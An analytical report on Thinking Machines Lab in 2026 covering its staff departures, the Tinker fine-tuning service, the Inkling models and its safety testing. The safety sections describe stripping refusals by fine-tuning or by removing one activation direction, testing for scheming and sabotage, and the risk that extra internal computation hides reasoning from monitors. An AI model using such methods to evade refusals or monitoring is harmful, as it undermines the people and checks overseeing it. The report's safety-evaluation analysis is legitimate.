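Thinking Machines Lab kept growing during these departures. Its headcount had passed 150 by May, and it was hiring from Meta as well as losing people to it. Other AI companies also had trouble keeping staff. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost the researchers Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic in July 2026. Axios also found that some researchers expected their bargaining power to shrink as AI took over more of their work, which would be a reason to accept a large offer quickly. Given this movement across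 the industry, losing a third of a founding team isn't strong evidence of a problem specific to this lab, though losing four of six co-founders is more unusual.

### Weng's return to OpenAI

In the last week of July 2026, two weeks after the lab released its first model, Inkling, Weng announced that she was leaving for health reasons. By 29 July OpenAI had confirmed that she would rejoin to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build more capable successors (Constantin, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, 2026).

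Her farewell letter helps explain the quick return. According to Huxiu, she wrote that she still loved AI but wanted a job with a clearer scope in a more predictable setting, and that she didn't want to be a co-founder again. Her interests had also been moving towards the new job. On 4 July she published an essay on her personal blog about how the software around a model, including its tools and the way it manages information, could help the model improve at research.

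It is hard to tell whether Weng's new job counts as safety work. Many safety researchers worry that recursive self-improvement could make AI more capable faster than people can check it. Someone with her background might make that process safer or might mainly speed it up, and OpenAI's brief description fits either. In the same month, Schulman signed Pacing the Frontier, which calls for ways to pace automated AI research. The two positions don't necessarily conflict, since a person can work on automated research and still want a way to slow it down.

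Where people went after leaving is better evidence of whether they left over safety than their public statements, which were few and polite. None of the 13 people Business Insider reported as leaving went to Anthropic, where a researcher unhappy with the lab's approach to safety might well have looked first. That is a reason to doubt that many of them left over safety, but not a conclusive one, because Meta was recruiting aggressively.

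At least six founding members, including Weng, had gone to OpenAI by the end of July, which also counts against the idea that people had joined Murati because they distrusted OpenAI on safety. Some of them may have had doubts about its safety record, but not enough to keep them away.

After Weng left, Schulman was the only remaining co-founder who had led safety or alignment work before joining. He was still chief scientist, a job that covers much more than safety. The lab hasn't published how its founders divided their duties, so it's unclear whether Weng had been in charge of safety work or whether Schulman took it over.

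## Did the lab's later work follow the priorities it announced?

By December 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had kept most of the promises it made at launch. It had most fully kept its promise about customization, running a service for fine-tuning models and releasing several of its own models for people to adapt. Its safety testing exceeded its launch commitments, but in August 2026 it was still planning its rules for when to hold a model back.

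### Customization

The lab's first product was Tinker, a fine-tuning service that it opened to a limited group in October 2025. Customers choose an open-weight model and supply their own data and training method, and the lab runs the chips. Early users included researchers at Stanford University and Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Tinker uses a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W$ alone and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$:

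$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, so training adjusts only about 0.8% as many numbers as $W$ contains. The low rank limits how complicated the correction can be, but many customers can share one copy of the original model and each keep a small correction of their own, which saves a lot of hardware.

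Schulman and colleagues at the lab studied the limits of this method in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), which came out just before Tinker. They found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on datasets of the size normally used in post-training, as long as they applied it to every layer of the model. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the small correction could store. In reinforcement learning, even a rank of 1 was enough, probably because each reward measures only how well an answer did and so provides very little information.

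If a small correction can teach a model a company's way of working, a similarly small one can probably teach it to stop refusing harmful requests.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025, with support for models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. The lab released the first model of its own, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each piece of text, and the lab released the weights under a permissive licence. Thinking Machines' launch post, *Inkling* (2026), describes the model as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and recommends it as a base for customization.

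That admission matters because the lab had said in 2025 that it was building models at the frontier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling scored 29.7% without tools, against 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, its successor, Inkling 2 Small, did much better than the lab's earlier models, but Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) put it level with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models. So the lab has delivered on customization but not yet on frontier capability. This probably made its safety decisions easier, since most of the hard ones concern models more dangerous than any already public.

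### Multimodality and collaboration

Earlier in 2026, the lab previewed what it calls interaction models, which can listen and speak at the same time, whereas an ordinary voice assistant waits for the user to finish before it starts work. The lab's research model, TML-Interaction-Small, processes conversation in 200-millisecond slices. Particle.news' *Thinking Machines Introduces Interaction Models for Real-Time, Multimodal AI* explains that it keeps talking while a slower model does harder work in the background.

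On the FD-bench benchmark, the lab measured a delay of under 0.4 seconds before its model took its turn. *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions* gives the delay as 0.57 seconds for Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-live and 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0. Only selected partners could use the lab's model at first.

Faster replies help oversight by making it easier to interrupt an AI system that is going wrong. But the lab's promise was about people and AI working well together, and the benchmark measures speed. The lab concedes in its essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human* that joint performance is more complex to measure and that no lab can do it alone.

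Its later models also look fairly similar to other labs'. The lab trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks and, in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), advertised its gains in "long-horizon autonomous work". Inkling could take in audio, but the newer model's announcement lists only text and image input. This doesn't break the lab's launch promise not to focus "solely" on autonomous systems, but it does suggest that the contrast some reporters drew in 2025 between Thinking Machines and rivals more focused on autonomy has faded.

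The lab has shown its models doing some AI development. At Inkling's launch, staff asked the model to fine-tune itself into a version that never uses the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, made the data, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. This demonstration was harmless, but Inkling 2 Small's announcement has a section on "autoresearch", so the lab is now contributing to the automation of AI development, the trend that worried Schulman enough to sign Pacing the Frontier.

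### Testing for misuse

In 2025 the lab promised to prevent misuse of its released models while leaving users as free as possible. Inkling was the first full test of that promise. Besides misuse, the lab checked for problems that the launch commitment had not mentioned: flattery, manipulation, encouragement of delusions, unhealthy emotional dependence, and deception and sabotage by the model.

One of the benchmarks it used, FORTRESS, measures the trade-off between safety and freedom directly. Half of it consists of adversarial prompts that seek help with serious crimes such as making weapons. The other half consists of harmless prompts on similar subjects. A model that refuses everything does well on the adversarial half and badly on the benign one. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives these scores, where higher is better in both columns:

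| Model | Developer | Open weights? | Adversarial | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | Yes | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Yes | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Yes | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Yes | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | No | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Inkling had the highest adversarial score of the six open-weight models on the card and still answered most harmless questions, which is a good result for a first model. But GPT-5.6 Sol did better on both measures, so Inkling's remaining failures aren't simply a result of giving users more freedom. Inkling also scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, another test of refusing harmful requests, but all nine models on the card scored at least 98%, so this result does little to distinguish it.

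Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated. Thinking Machines' essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from around the start of August 2026, reported that none of them had found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models.

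Still, outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The model card gives scores only for FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. For the tests on weapons, hacking and loss of control, it gives only written descriptions and conclusions. In *Inkling*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs.

The card also acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests disguised as role-play or phrased indirectly. It recommends that developers add their own filters, such as Llama Guard. This is reasonable advice for a company running a chatbot, but it won't stop someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, because they won't install the filter.

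### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

Open weights make the lab's promise to prevent misuse much harder to keep. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can watch for abuse, fix a fault or cut off a customer. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the refusals away, and the company can't withdraw the copies. An account unaffiliated with the lab has already posted a copy of *Inkling* on Hugging Face, so people could still download the model if the lab deleted its own files.

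The lab accepts that refusals aren't a durable safeguard for open models, so it fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and hacking tests on them. The altered models gave no help beyond what comparable open models already offer. The experiment was highly relevant because it approximates what an attacker would do soon after release.

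Training a model to comply with harmful requests may not be the worst an attacker could do, because it only reveals abilities the model already has. A well-funded group could also train the model on specialist material to give it new ones. In work the lab cites, OpenAI tried something closer to this before releasing its own open models in 2025, training one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

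The comparison to existing open models can also miss risk that accumulates across releases. If ten developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each could find that its own model adds no material risk, even though the total increase is large. Thinking Machines partly anticipates this, writing that such a finding is "important but not sufficient" and that it also considered whether Inkling made harmful abilities easier to use.

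The case against open weights gets stronger as models improve. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and written working attacks without human guidance. If anyone could download a model like that, criminals might use it long before hospitals and small businesses had repaired their systems. Thinking Machines cites this example and says that releasing weights indiscriminately isn't safe.

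It replies that closed models have drawbacks too, because they concentrate knowledge and power in a few companies and prevent outsiders from inspecting the choices a developer made. Much of what researchers know about the weakness of refusals comes from open models. For instance, they found that removing a single direction from a model's internal activity can switch refusals off. Defenders can also fine-tune open models to find and repair software flaws.

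These are good reasons to release a model like Inkling, which is weaker than the best closed models. They are less convincing for a model like Mythos Preview, since an attacker needs only one unrepaired system, while defenders have to repair them all. The lab seems to agree, because it proposes widening access in stages. A model might start with a few trusted users, then open to monitored public use, and the lab would release its weights only if the evidence supported it. A hosted service like Tinker fits in between, because customers can fine-tune a model there while the lab keeps the weights and can revoke access.

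The plan also calls for removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release. The lab hypothesizes that a model learns much of the practical detail of tasks such as handling a pathogen from particular documents, and couldn't work it out by reasoning alone. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered such documents out of a model's training data and found that it did worse on tests of dangerous biology without losing its general abilities. But their models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right papers would get around the filter. Inkling's model card says only that the lab's data processing "may include" filtering for safety, so it is unclear whether the lab tried this.

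Inkling 2 Small was an early test of the staged approach. The lab released it through Tinker on 5 November 2026 with closed weights, and planned to open them the following week after outside safety testing. Meanwhile, customers could fine-tune the model but not download the results. Artificial Analysis expected it to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China, so the lab had more reason for caution than with Inkling, whose weights it had published on the first day.

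But a week is too short for what the essay said early access should do, which was to let defenders prepare and let the lab watch how people misuse a model. Announcing the expected date before the tests were complete also suggests that the lab thought it knew how they would turn out. That may have been reasonable for this model, since Chinese open models already scored higher, but it makes the episode weak evidence of what the lab would do if a test went badly.

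Thinking Machines describes the plan as "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". The plan doesn't specify what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next or what should stop it, but the lab promises a more detailed framework with "stop conditions". Those conditions would serve the same purpose as the capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI already had when the lab launched. In November, the lab still cited the August essay as its approach when it announced Inkling 2 Small.

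### Recipes and alignment research

The lab has shared a lot of technical knowledge, as it promised, but more about training than about safety. The Tinker Cookbook, an open-source toolkit, contains code for more than half a dozen common kinds of fine-tuning. One post on the lab's research blog, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by Horace He and colleagues, explains why a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt even when its settings should rule that out. It traces the problem to the way servers group requests together and shows how to prevent it. The fix helps safety researchers, who need repeated tests to give the same result, but it helps everyone else who trains models just as much.

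The August essay comes closest to a shared safety recipe. It explains which kinds of tests the lab ran and why, but another developer couldn't use it to reproduce them.

On alignment, the lab had committed to sharing code, datasets and model specs with outside researchers. The most relevant paper is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Jifan Zhang, Schulman and three others. The researchers wanted to find where the principles in model specs conflict or are too vague to follow. They generated a very large set of requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. For example, a question about charging different prices in rich and poor regions sets business success against fairness.

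They put these requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Disagreement was a good way to find faults in a spec, because when several models trained on the same spec behave differently, the spec probably doesn't settle the question. Where OpenAI's models disagreed sharply with one another, frequent violations of OpenAI's spec were 5 to 13 times more common.

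This is useful alignment research, and Schulman's authorship shows that he kept working on the subject after leaving Anthropic. The paper is weaker evidence of Thinking Machines' priorities as a company, because most of the team were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme and the paper tests other companies' models.

The lab's own spec is harder to assess because neither the model card nor the August essay sets out its contents, though Scale AI checked Inkling for violations of it. The lab also gives little detail about its training data, which it describes as coming from public sources, third parties and synthetic generation. AIAL, a Dublin research group on AI accountability, gave Inkling's public summary of that data a C+.

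Publishing the weights arguably makes up for some of this. Researchers with the full model can study its internal workings in ways that no dataset or spec would allow, and can use Tinker to see how fine-tuning changes its behaviour. In August the lab said it would soon offer grants for safety work on Tinker, and it was recruiting for a safety team. Its job advertisements a year earlier had no separate safety category.

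There is some sign of this work in Inkling 2 Mini, a small open-weight model from 20 November 2026. The model passes each piece of text through its middle 12 layers three times, so it does more computation without more parameters. But developers often check a model's intentions by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and extra internal computation could mean that less of the real reasoning appears there. The lab studied whether that written reasoning could still be monitored, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). The check was sensible, and a lab with no interest in alignment could easily have skipped it.

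### Alignment without a centre

*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published five days before Inkling, is the lab's fullest statement of what it thinks alignment is for. It argues that human values, like practical know-how, are scattered among individuals and keep changing, so no single developer can collect them. It also argues that a model trained in one place carries its owner's values, and that whoever controls it has power that others will want to capture. If AI also does most of the valuable work, the essay warns, governments and companies will depend less on ordinary people and have less reason to care about them.

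The lab argues that prompts don't solve this because they change a model's surface behaviour but leave its deeper habits in place. If prompts could easily change a central model's core behaviour, the model would be easy to attack. In its view, users therefore need to be able to change the weights. Alignment would then belong to a whole population of AI systems "raised in different places, disagreeing, competing, and learning from each other".

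The worry about concentrated power is serious, and some people in AI safety share it. It differs from the worry that a capable system will act against everyone's wishes. Having a variety of models helps with that second danger only if they fail in different ways, and thousands of customized models descended from Inkling could all inherit the same flaw.

The lab acknowledges in the essay that the power to shape a model is "also the power to shape it for ill", and says it will research safer models that people can still own. But it doesn't say which limits, if any, should apply to every model regardless of what its owner wants. The markets it cites as an example work partly because they have laws against fraud and theft.

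Inkling doesn't quite follow the essay either. The essay criticises labs for training each flagship model on the output of the last one, because the new model inherits the old one's traits. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the lab used data generated by other companies' open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training. Customers who fine-tune Inkling to express their own values may therefore be starting with a model that has inherited some of Kimi's traits.
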